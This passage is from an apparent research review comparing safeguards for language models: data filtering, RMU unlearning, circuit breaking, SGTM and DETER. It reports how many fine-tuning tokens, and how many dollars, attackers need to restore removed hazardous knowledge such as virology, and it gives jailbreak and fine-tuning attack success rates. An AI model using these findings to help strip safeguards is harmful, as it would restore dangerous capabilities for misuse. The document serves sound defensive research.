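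The poor result for document filtering depends partly on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the model trained on document-filtered data rarely refused ordinary requests. So the experiment is good evidence that filtering and refusal training can work together, but weaker evidence that document filtering interferes with refusal training.

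### RMU against three kinds of filtering

To compare filtering with unlearning, Rathi and Radford applied RMU to ordinary models, with PubMed papers as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. They then fine-tuned every protected model on PubMed text until its medical loss matched the unfiltered model's, and counted the tokens this took.

At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many. Before the attack, RMU had looked by far the strongest, with a medical loss about three times that of token removal, but most of this lead disappeared within a couple of steps. Token removal therefore took almost nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering. Replacing a document filter with a token filter would improve resistance to the attack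 more than replacing RMU with a document filter.

With every safeguard, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, and the share fell fastest for RMU. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering's advantage will keep growing. They may be right, but they used the same RMU settings at every model size, and RMU settings transfer poorly between models. Some of RMU's decline could therefore come from settings that suited the small models better than the large ones.

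It may seem odd that filtering gets more effective with scale while also getting easier to undo. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explain how both can be true. They trained chess models on ordinary games but withheld some or all of the training signal for replies to check. Let f be the share of that signal they kept, and let τ be how much the rest of the training contributes to the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. Compared with a fully trained model at the same general level, withholding the signal multiplies the odds of a legal reply by

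(f + τ) / (1 + τ).

As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.014. With no examples kept, the multiplier therefore fell from 0.13 to 0.014, so the deficit grew roughly tenfold. If a filter misses 3% of the examples, the multiplier falls only from 0.16 to 0.04, and it can never go below 0.03. This might help explain why Rathi and Radford's document filter, which left more medical text in the corpus, fell so far behind token removal. But the formula fitted chess much better than most of the other skills Marosi and Antal tested, and they did not test medicine.

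The models still learned a good deal about check from the rest of the game, so they needed little training to acquire the missing skill. When Marosi and Antal restored the signal to their most advanced chess models, the models reached the required level with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. An equally difficult but arbitrary rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real one, so the models had not simply become faster at learning everything.

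So a large model may quickly learn a subject it was never trained on, which makes a filtered model of the same size more important as a control in relearning tests.

### RMU and filtering in two other studies

Two more papers test RMU and filtering against the same attack. Both mainly introduce methods applied during pretraining, but include the older methods for comparison.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They selected articles to filter using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Their weak filter removed the biology articles, and their strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They applied RMU to the model trained on unfiltered data. To attack each model, they fine-tuned it on equal amounts of biology and other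 text until its biology loss reached that of the unfiltered model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) followed Rathi and Radford more closely, using medicine as the subject and PubMed as the attack text. But they applied RMU to models already trained on filtered data, so their experiment measures how much RMU adds to filtering.

The table gives forget-domain tokens in millions. A ratio below 1 means RMU was easier to undo than the filter. Rathi and Radford reported ratios for their comparison, so their rows have no token counts.

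| Study and model size | RMU applied to | Filter | Tokens to undo RMU | Tokens to undo filter | RMU ÷ filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8B | Unfiltered model | Document | – | – | 0.67 |
| Same | Unfiltered model | Loss masking | – | – | 0.33 |
| Same | Unfiltered model | Token removal | – | – | 0.08 |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254M | Unfiltered model | Weak | 13 | 85 | 0.15 |
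| Same | Unfiltered model | Strict | 13 | 92 | 0.14 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 113M | Filtered model | Document | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| Same, 224M | Filtered model | Document | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.43 |
| Same, 521M | Filtered model | Document | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1.40 |
| Same, 1.03B | Filtered model | Document | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.47 |

When RMU started from an unfiltered model, it always did worse than filtering. In Shilov and colleagues' test, the corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens. To catch up, the weakly filtered model had to be trained on the equivalent of more than 60% of those tokens, while the RMU model needed less than 10%.

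Glarou and Jaggi's ratios above 1 don't contradict this. The attacker first has to undo RMU and then still faces a filtered model, so the combination should last at least as long as filtering alone. Each step of their attack used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered models caught up after two or three steps and those that also had RMU after about four. RMU therefore added only roughly one step of fine-tuning, which agrees with what O'Brien and colleagues found when they added circuit breaking to their filtered models.

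Glarou and Jaggi also tested token removal without RMU. At 113 million parameters, undoing it took 1.26 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering, slightly fewer than undoing RMU on top of the document filter. At about one billion parameters, it took 2.16 times as many, far more than RMU. Token filtering thus became relatively harder to undo as models grew, although by much less than the factor of nearly nine that Rathi and Radford's results imply.

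### Why the numbers are so far apart

The starting model explains why some ratios are above 1 and others below, but it leaves much larger differences unexplained. Undoing Shilov and colleagues' weak filter took 85 million tokens, about 700 times as many as the 0.12 million it took to undo Glarou and Jaggi's filter on a model of similar size.

Much of this probably comes from the loss the attacker had to reach. Shilov and colleagues' attacker had to match a model trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, tested on other articles of the same kind, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's had to match a model trained on web pages, tested on PubMed papers. The PubMed target is much easier to reach, because a model can lower its loss on medical papers just by learning their writing style. Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models also needed only a small reduction, because they started only about 0.2 above the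 unfiltered model's loss.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers to medical questions when it counted as recovered. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model gave them slightly less probability after the attack than before it. On average, it still gave each token of a correct answer less than a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model did. So matching the loss on PubMed did not mean that the model had learned the missing medicine. Rathi and Radford used the same kind of stopping point, which is a reason for caution about their ratios too.

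The subject and the classifier affect how many target documents a filter misses. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of all tokens to catch 99% of medical documents, and more than half of what they removed was not medical. They would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus if they had used the threshold with the best F1 score. Rathi and Radford set their filters by the best F1 score, though with a more accurate classifier. A filter that misses more documents is generally easier to undo, which makes RMU look better by comparison.

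Removing more data also weakens the model in other subjects. Shilov and colleagues' two filters were almost equally effective on biology, with slowdowns of about 20 and 25, and the strict filter lasted only 8% longer under attack than the weak one. But on medicine, chemistry and the environment, the strict filter left the model at a level an ordinary model would reach with 67% less compute, compared with 7% less for the weak filter.

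A poorly tuned attack makes any safeguard look stronger. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that undid each safeguard fastest. At the largest model size, the best rate for RMU was twice the best rate for filtering, so using one fixed rate would have favoured one of the two. Rathi and Radford also searched, but at two of their six model sizes the best rate was the highest they tried, so a faster attack may exist. Shilov and colleagues report no search. Each step of their attack also used 260,000 biology tokens, about twice what Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo a filter completely, so they could not have detected such a fast recovery.

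The results also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the weights. Glarou and Jaggi used Muon for their main models. When they used the more common AdamW for both pretraining and the attack, undoing the filtering at 113 million parameters took twice as many tokens, and RMU's ratio fell from 1.34 to about 1.2.

### What a fair comparison has to match

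A fair test uses the pair of models described earlier, one filtered and one unfiltered, and applies RMU to the unfiltered one. Researchers can also apply RMU to a filtered model, but they should report that result separately because it measures the combined effect of the two methods. They also need to retune RMU at each model size and report what share of the hazardous documents the filter missed.

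The protected models should be about equally good at everything else before the attack, since a damaged model may be slow to learn anything. Glarou and Jaggi allowed RMU somewhat more general damage than filtering, which if anything should have made RMU look more durable. When Shilov and colleagues tested their own method, they took the filtered model from an earlier point in its training, when its general loss matched that of the model they were comparing it with. Nobody has yet done this for RMU.

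The attacker should use the same text against every model, with the best learning rate for each and steps small enough to show the difference. Reporting results at several fixed amounts of fine-tuning text would also help, because a single amount can make two safeguards look equally weak or equally strong. Roland and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same sample of about 0.5 million tokens and measure how much of the subject comes back. With that many tokens, all of Glarou and Jaggi's filtered and RMU models would already have counted as recovered, while Shilov and colleagues' models would have had only two steps of training.

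None of the three studies attacked a refusal-trained model alongside the others, so they don't show where refusal training would rank. Loss on medical papers would be a poor measure for ranking it, because a refusal-trained model might predict the papers as well as it did before that training and so count as fully recovered before the attack began. A comparison of all three approaches has to score models' answers to questions instead.

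## What filtering does not prevent

A user can still give a filtered model the missing facts by pasting a paper into the prompt, letting the model search the web, or fine-tuning it on the missing text. Filtering also seems less effective at preventing bad behavior, such as toxic language, than at keeping a model from learning facts.

### When the prompt supplies the facts

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI made a separate test for this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstracts from WMDP's biology forget set and asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

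The filtered models, like the unfiltered model, did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed much of their knowledge about viruses, but they could still use information in the prompt. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking tended not to give the right answer even when the prompt contained it. However, none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts.

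Perfect unlearning would also fail the open-book test, because it would produce a model equivalent to one retrained without the hazardous papers, and that model could still use the information in an abstract it is given. Circuit breaking does better because it interferes with the whole topic, wherever the information comes from. This is a good reason to add it to a filtered model behind an API, especially one that can search the web. However, it would presumably also hinder a vaccine researcher who wants help with a paper.

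The open-book test covers the easiest case for an attacker. If anyone can answer the question after reading the abstract, the model has added very little. The test doesn't measure whether a model can find dozens of papers and combine them into a working plan. That ability would make search more dangerous, but it probably requires some of the background knowledge that filtering removes.

### Fifty dollars of compute, and the cost of the data

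In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models' scores rose under the fine-tuning attack, although they stayed below the unfiltered model's. Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, therefore put the result too strongly when he said in the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

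The attack was also cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it cost about $50, based on the running times in *Deep Ignorance*. Four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so one run that updates all the weights takes close to ten chip-hours, priced at $5 each.

A rough check gives a similar answer. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so 305 million tokens on a 6.9-billion-parameter model take

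6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100 chip would need about ten hours for this at the efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper.

One estimate puts the cost of reversing the filter at less than $100. The experiment behind it doesn't quite show this, because the filtered models had not caught up when the run ended. But each training step cost about half a cent, so 3,000 more would add only $15. EleutherAI similarly argues that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more. Filtering's advantage over earlier safeguards also looks smaller in dollars, since undoing a safeguard that fails after 400 steps would cost $2 at the same price per step.

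Before this estimate appeared, EleutherAI argued that good text may be harder to obtain than compute. The attack used a collection of 24,453 papers, and the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker might therefore need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to get suitable text. Text with real hazardous detail might be even harder to assemble, since the WMDP papers are a fairly harmless substitute for it.

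The $200,000 figure is weak support for this. Much of the money presumably went to experts for writing and checking the questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, which is public. A better argument is that the choice of text clearly mattered, since the documents the filter had removed worked less well in the attack than the WMDP papers. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody understands well how the effort of building a hazardous dataset relates to what a model learns from it. So $50 is a reasonable estimate of the cost to an attacker who already has the right text and knows how to fine-tune a model, but the cost to anyone else is unknown.

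### Filtering viruses out of protein models

In some fields, such as protein modeling, the data is already public, and an attacker's main expense is compute. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden units in sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights and rely on filtering as a safeguard. They left a large amount of viral data out of the training sets for Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known biological models.

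Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. A narrower filter removed only the viral proteins, which made up 0.9%.

The damage was mostly limited to viral proteins and grew with model size. One test scored the models by the rank correlation between their predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with narrow filtering. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

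The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, the narrower filter lowered the average viral score by 0.124. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral sequences best, so those scores had the most room to fall. For the family that includes influenza, the drop was only 0.018, so a developer worried about influenza would have gained very little on this test.

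Fine-tuning on the removed viral sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The table gives the compute needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting hidden amino acids. It covers the broadest filter and one of the slowest groups to recover, which is mostly viruses that infect bacteria. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. Prices are based on $4 per H100-hour.

| Model size (parameters) | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
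|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

Performance on proteins from dangerous human pathogens recovered sooner, taking about a third as much compute at 650 million parameters as the group in the table. The recovery also carried over to other tasks. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the restored 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements, it scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on new viral proteins, while a filtered model with the same training scored 0.063 behind the unfiltered one.

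Even training on permitted data restored some of the ability. Training the filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins raised its viral score from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved from this training, so it stayed ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' WMDP scores, presumably because those articles have less in common with virology than non-viral proteins have with viral ones.

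### A disagreement about scale

Maiwald and colleagues agree with Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text, that filtering does more damage to larger models. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues report that this share grows with model size.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams chose the amount of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so their largest model saw about 30 times as many tokens as their smallest. Even if the largest model had needed three times as many tokens to recover, those tokens would have been a tenth as large a share of its pretraining. In the protein study, all the models had the same amount of pretraining, so any increase in the tokens needed also increased the share.

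The protein result is also less certain for the largest model. Recovery clearly took more tokens at 650 million parameters than at 150 million. But each token takes 4.1 times as much compute at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, so the number of tokens the 650-million-parameter model needed would have required about 17 to 19 exaFLOPs in the largest model, which is within the measured range of 14 to 24. The total compute needed for recovery rises with model size, but the number of tokens may not rise beyond 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, which is another reason for caution.

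They suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That may be true for a hobbyist, but at 3 billion parameters the cost is still less than $80. Their results are more encouraging about controlling the data itself. When they removed only some viral families, the models got worse mostly at those families, so knowledge of one family didn't easily make up for missing data on another. Restricting access to sequences from a dangerous family might therefore keep models from getting good at it.

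### Why filtering toxic text can backfire

The studies discussed so far removed facts from the training data. Developers also filter out toxic text, such as abuse and slurs, with less encouraging results. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that this filtering made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, not the team behind WMDP) studied how toxic pretraining data affects later attempts to make a model less toxic. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a message board known for abuse. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxic text while it generates text. The table gives toxicity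 from 0 to 100 for one of their two sets of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it left the two models about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, so the score of 2.6 makes that model look better than it is. Beyond 10%, adding more 4chan text made steering less effective again.

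Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to suppress without affecting them. One result that supports this is that simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the 4chan model's activations than from the clean model's. The evidence from jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, an optimised string succeeded on 38.5% of harmful requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, but with only 200 requests, a difference that size could be due to chance.

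Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied a broader range of harmful text. They scored web pages for harmfulness, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them, and gave all the models the same kind of safety training. The models they compared then refused nearly every harmful request. After the researchers fine-tuned these models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on the model trained on unfiltered text and 43.8% on the model trained only on the safest pages.

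Filtering didn't help, though a five-point difference between two small models is not strong evidence that it did harm. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model has to see unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. They got much better results when they put the material back in another form, with explanations of the harm or examples of refusal. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) continues that line of work.

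### Knowledge and propensity

EleutherAI proposes that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. Propensities require no precise information, so a model trained on ordinary English can produce rude text even if its training data contains no insults. But it can't easily infer which mutations appeared in a particular laboratory study of bird flu, and only a few documents report them.

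To test this, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and one that they describe as filtered. They gave each model 250 harmful requests, and a language model graded each reply on whether it complied and how useful it would be. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The fine-tuning attacks used 3,900 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers.

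| Attack | Unfiltered | Filtered | Unfiltered with circuit breaking | Filtered with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Filtering alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, and the filtered model was easier to attack with examples in the prompt. These results fit the proposal, but filtering seemed to help when the researchers added circuit breaking, which the proposal doesn't obviously predict.

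The comparison may not isolate filtering, though. The "filtered" model's file name suggests that its training text also included Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags. The unfiltered model's file name suggests that it had the extra fine-tuning on mathematics, which is known to weaken refusals and might explain its score of 0.16 without any attack. If so, the test shows that the combination of filtering and these additions failed against these attacks, but it is weaker evidence of what filtering alone would do.

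The two lines of research also measure different things. If a filtered model gives a confident but useless answer to a request for a dangerous laboratory method, a test of compliance may count that as a failure, while a test of knowledge counts it as a success. Filtering could therefore keep a model from helping without making it refuse, so the results may conflict less than they appear to.

Other results suggest that the kind of behaviour is only part of the explanation. The Kimi model that Moonshot trained without cybersecurity material still did well on the company's hacking test, even though knowledge of hacking is fairly precise. Rathi and Radford's token filter kept out a great deal of medical knowledge, although that knowledge is scattered across the web. Fine-tuning also restored what the filter had removed about viral proteins, which are very precise data and make up a tiny share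 of known sequences.

A better rule might be that filtering works best when a model cannot derive the missing material from what remains and an attacker cannot get hold of the text. Insults and much of hacking can be derived from what remains, and attackers can get hold of protein sequences. Detailed virology meets both conditions reasonably well, which may be why the results in *Deep Ignorance* look so good. A proper test would filter facts and toxic text from the same corpus, train models of the same size and attack them in the same way.

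The distinction also matters when reading developers' claims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists data filtering among the language model's safety measures. The filter removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and the report defers filtering aimed at individual harms to future training. The filter Beam used may be useful, but it gives no reason to think the model lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses.

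### Hazards found late, and harmless text lost

A developer has to decide what to filter before training begins. If a new danger is discovered a year later, filtering it out requires training the model again. One training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 chip-hours, or around $63,000 at $4 per chip-hour, for a model that is small and weak by current standards. Retraining a leading model would cost far more. Retraining also doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

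*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) gives this as a reason to study unlearning, and adds that hazardous knowledge may enter a model when somebody else fine-tunes it, which the original developer can't prevent by filtering the pretraining data. This second reason is probably the best remaining argument for unlearning. It applies mainly to models behind an API, because the developer can still replace them, but the developer can also use refusal training and filter users' questions there.

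Kale and Harris also object that filtering out a concept removes its harmless uses. For example, knowing how attackers break into networks helps people defend them. Their benchmark therefore pairs 2,583 harmful uses of 68 such concepts with harmless uses of the same concepts. They fine-tuned models on both halves and then tried to unlearn the harmful half.

Unlearning didn't solve the problem either. On the smallest model, gradient ascent combined with training on the harmless half reduced the overlap with harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12, but the overlap with harmless ones also fell, from 0.70 to 0.09. All four unlearning methods in the study separated harmful from harmless uses less well than a model fine-tuned only on the harmless half. That model is in effect a filtered one, with the text filtered by use instead of topic. Filtering a whole pretraining corpus that way would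 be much harder, since a paper on how a virus spreads may serve both uses.

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* selected documents by topic and removed a lot of medical text, including an article on why patients reject lung transplants and a study of blood cells in people with hepatitis B. EleutherAI found no clear loss of general ability, but its two main MMLU scores, one for biology and one for everything else, exclude virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. So it isn't clear whether a medical student would lose less from filtering than from RMU, which halved Zephyr-7B's virology score.

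The open-book result means that a filtered model can still explain the hepatitis study to that student if they paste it in, even though the model never saw it in training. A model with RMU or circuit breaking might not be able to do this.

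## Methods that act during pretraining or by distillation

Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels, because training on a hazardous document that the filter misses affects all of the model's weights, and the model learns nothing from harmless documents removed by mistake. Unlearning needs far fewer labels, but it leaves knowledge in the weights that fine-tuning can quickly restore. Three newer methods are intermediate between filtering and unlearning. Selective gradient masking trains the model on hazardous documents but confines what it learns from them to a few weights, which the developer later deletes. DETER takes the documents that a filter has removed and uses them during pretraining to push the model away from their subject. The third method applies unlearning to one model and then trains a new model to imitate it.

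### Confining a subject to a few weights

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is Shilov and colleagues' improved version of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Both methods control which weights a piece of training text can change.

Before training, the developer reserves part of the network for the forget topic. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 of 4,096 MLP units and 1 of 32 attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier words. A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups:

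| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the forget topic | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Everything else | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which deletes whatever they had learned. The model still works because it has learned to predict harmless text without those weights.

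Gradient routing blocks the training signal at the activations. This distorts the updates to other weights, and forget text can still change some of the weights that the developer keeps. SGTM computes all the updates normally, then discards those that forget text would make to the kept weights. The difference was large on Wikipedia, where a model trained with gradient routing performed about as well as a model trained on filtered text had after 20% of its training.

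### Why a missed document does less harm

If a filter misses a Spanish story in a corpus that should be all English, the story trains every weight, and the model keeps the Spanish it learns. Under SGTM, an unlabelled Spanish story can also change every weight. But the reserved weights have already learned Spanish from the labelled stories, so the model uses them to predict this one, and most of the new learning happens in them too. The developer then deletes it along with what those weights learned from the labelled stories. Cloud and colleagues called this effect absorption.

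Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring how strongly test stories in each language would change each group of weights without masking. Spanish stories would mostly change the reserved weights, and English stories would mostly change the kept weights, but the kept weights received updates of similar size from both languages. The size of the updates therefore can't fully explain how little Spanish the kept weights learned, and they suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

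The stories came from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, which they had Claude 3 Haiku translate into Spanish. They trained models of up to 64 million parameters on both languages and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure how much Spanish reached the kept weights, they also trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and looked for the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as SGTM. They define

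leakage = Spanish tokens the ordinary model needed / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, the largest model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter that missed the same stories would have a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage in the largest model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models.

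These figures may overstate how well SGTM works. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments, but not when they measured leakage. With the correction, SGTM still forgot more Spanish than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled. If the labels are complete, filtering works just as well and generally takes less compute.

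Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages have few words in common, whereas dangerous virology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment is a better test because its labelling errors were real. Shilov and colleagues gave each article a single topic, so an article on medicine could contain a lot of biology without being labelled as biology. They compared SGTM with their weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and their strict filter, which also removed articles on neighbouring subjects.

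The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and damaged the neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. It had a better trade-off between removing biology and preserving those subjects than either filter, and an experiment on removing military knowledge gave similar results.

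SGTM has a small compute penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues give as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The gap between SGTM and filtering is larger, because the filtered models used the compute they saved on biology to train on other subjects. On general knowledge, the SGTM model matched an ordinary model trained with 95% of the compute, while the weakly filtered model matched one trained with 110%, which puts SGTM about 14% behind weak filtering.

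SGTM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million biology tokens, the same as for the strict filter and seven times as many as for RMU. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter disappeared when Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability. The SGTM model relearned biology faster at first, which suggests the method had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

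SGTM's advantage is that it tolerates bad labels. This could matter a great deal for a real corpus, where harmless documents often contain hazardous passages. But the largest model tested had 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful WMDP score. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to fail, as filtering does, when a user pastes the missing information into the prompt.

### Two models from one training run

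A developer could also keep the version with the reserved weights intact and offer it to vetted researchers. In the main Wikipedia experiment, however, that version was also poor at biology, and an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. Shilov and colleagues reduced this figure to 30% by reserving more units and letting biology text change some of the shared weights, but the removal became less thorough. After deletion, the biology penalty was 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter.

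Roland and colleagues extended the idea with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that puts each category of dangerous knowledge in its own removable module. They found evidence that one model trained this way can approximate several models, each trained on data with a different category filtered out. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the results as preliminary and is not sure it will ever use GRAM in its production models.

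Filtering can also leave a developer with two models, one without the sensitive subject and one with it. Rathi and Radford argue that the developer could make the second by training the subject back into the filtered model at reasonable cost. With several sensitive subjects, however, the developer might have to train and serve a separate model for each combination, which GRAM would avoid.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

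A filter normally throws away the documents it removes. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi use some of them as examples of what the model should not learn.

They again filtered out medicine, removing 20% of the corpus's tokens, and kept the quarter of the removed material with the highest medical scores as a forget set. They trained normally on the filtered corpus but added one step of gradient ascent on the forget set every 50 steps. The learning rate for the gradient-ascent step was 5 times the current ordinary rate for their three smaller models and 3 times for the largest. The extra steps added about 2% to the compute.

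Gradient ascent works here, although it often ruins a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that gradient ascent and ordinary training complement each other. Gradient ascent makes the model's medical predictions worse, while ordinary training keeps improving its other predictions. The filtered corpus contains little medicine, so ordinary training does little to restore the medical predictions.

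An optimizer uses running averages of past gradients to decide each update. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and gradient ascent, and this choice also mattered. When they shared the averages in a 113-million-parameter model, loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. Medical loss also rose much more than with separate averages, but nearly all of the extra rise disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

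The attack on each model used PubMed papers, as in the test of RMU. The biology columns show how much the loss on correct answers to MMLU biology questions rose relative to the unfiltered model.

| Model size | Tokens to undo filtering (millions) | Tokens to undo DETER (millions) | DETER ÷ filtering | Biology loss, filtering | Biology loss, DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.05 | +0.49 | +1.01 |
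| 224M | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.07 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.53 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1.03B | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.36 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

DETER also weakened the models' knowledge of biology, but less so in the larger models. On average, the 113-million-parameter DETER model gave each token of a correct biology answer about 36% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it, compared with 61% after filtering alone. At a billion parameters, the figures were 55% and 64%. For medical answers, the largest DETER model's figure was below 2%. Loss on general web text rose by at most 0.04.

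DETER's advantage over filtering clearly grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model of each kind and used a gentler setting for the largest. Part of the growth came from filtering becoming easier to undo. The attack on DETER took about 0.017% of the number of tokens used in pretraining at 113 million parameters and 0.010% at a billion, so DETER's resistance did not grow relative to pretraining.

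The absolute numbers are also small. An attack with 2.09 million tokens takes 51 fine-tuning steps, compared with two or three steps for filtering alone. On a model of this size, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, a thousandth of the compute for the $50 attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, so it would cost about five cents at the same prices.

As in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison of RMU and filtering, a model could match the loss on PubMed without having learned the missing medicine. They therefore continued the attack on the largest models to about 16 million tokens and tested them on medical questions. The DETER model still did worse than the document-filtered model, as intended, but no worse than a token-filtered one, even though the token-filtered model had needed only about a ninth as many tokens to match the loss on PubMed. The factor of 20 therefore reflects how quickly a model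 learns to predict medical papers more than how long it lacks medical knowledge.

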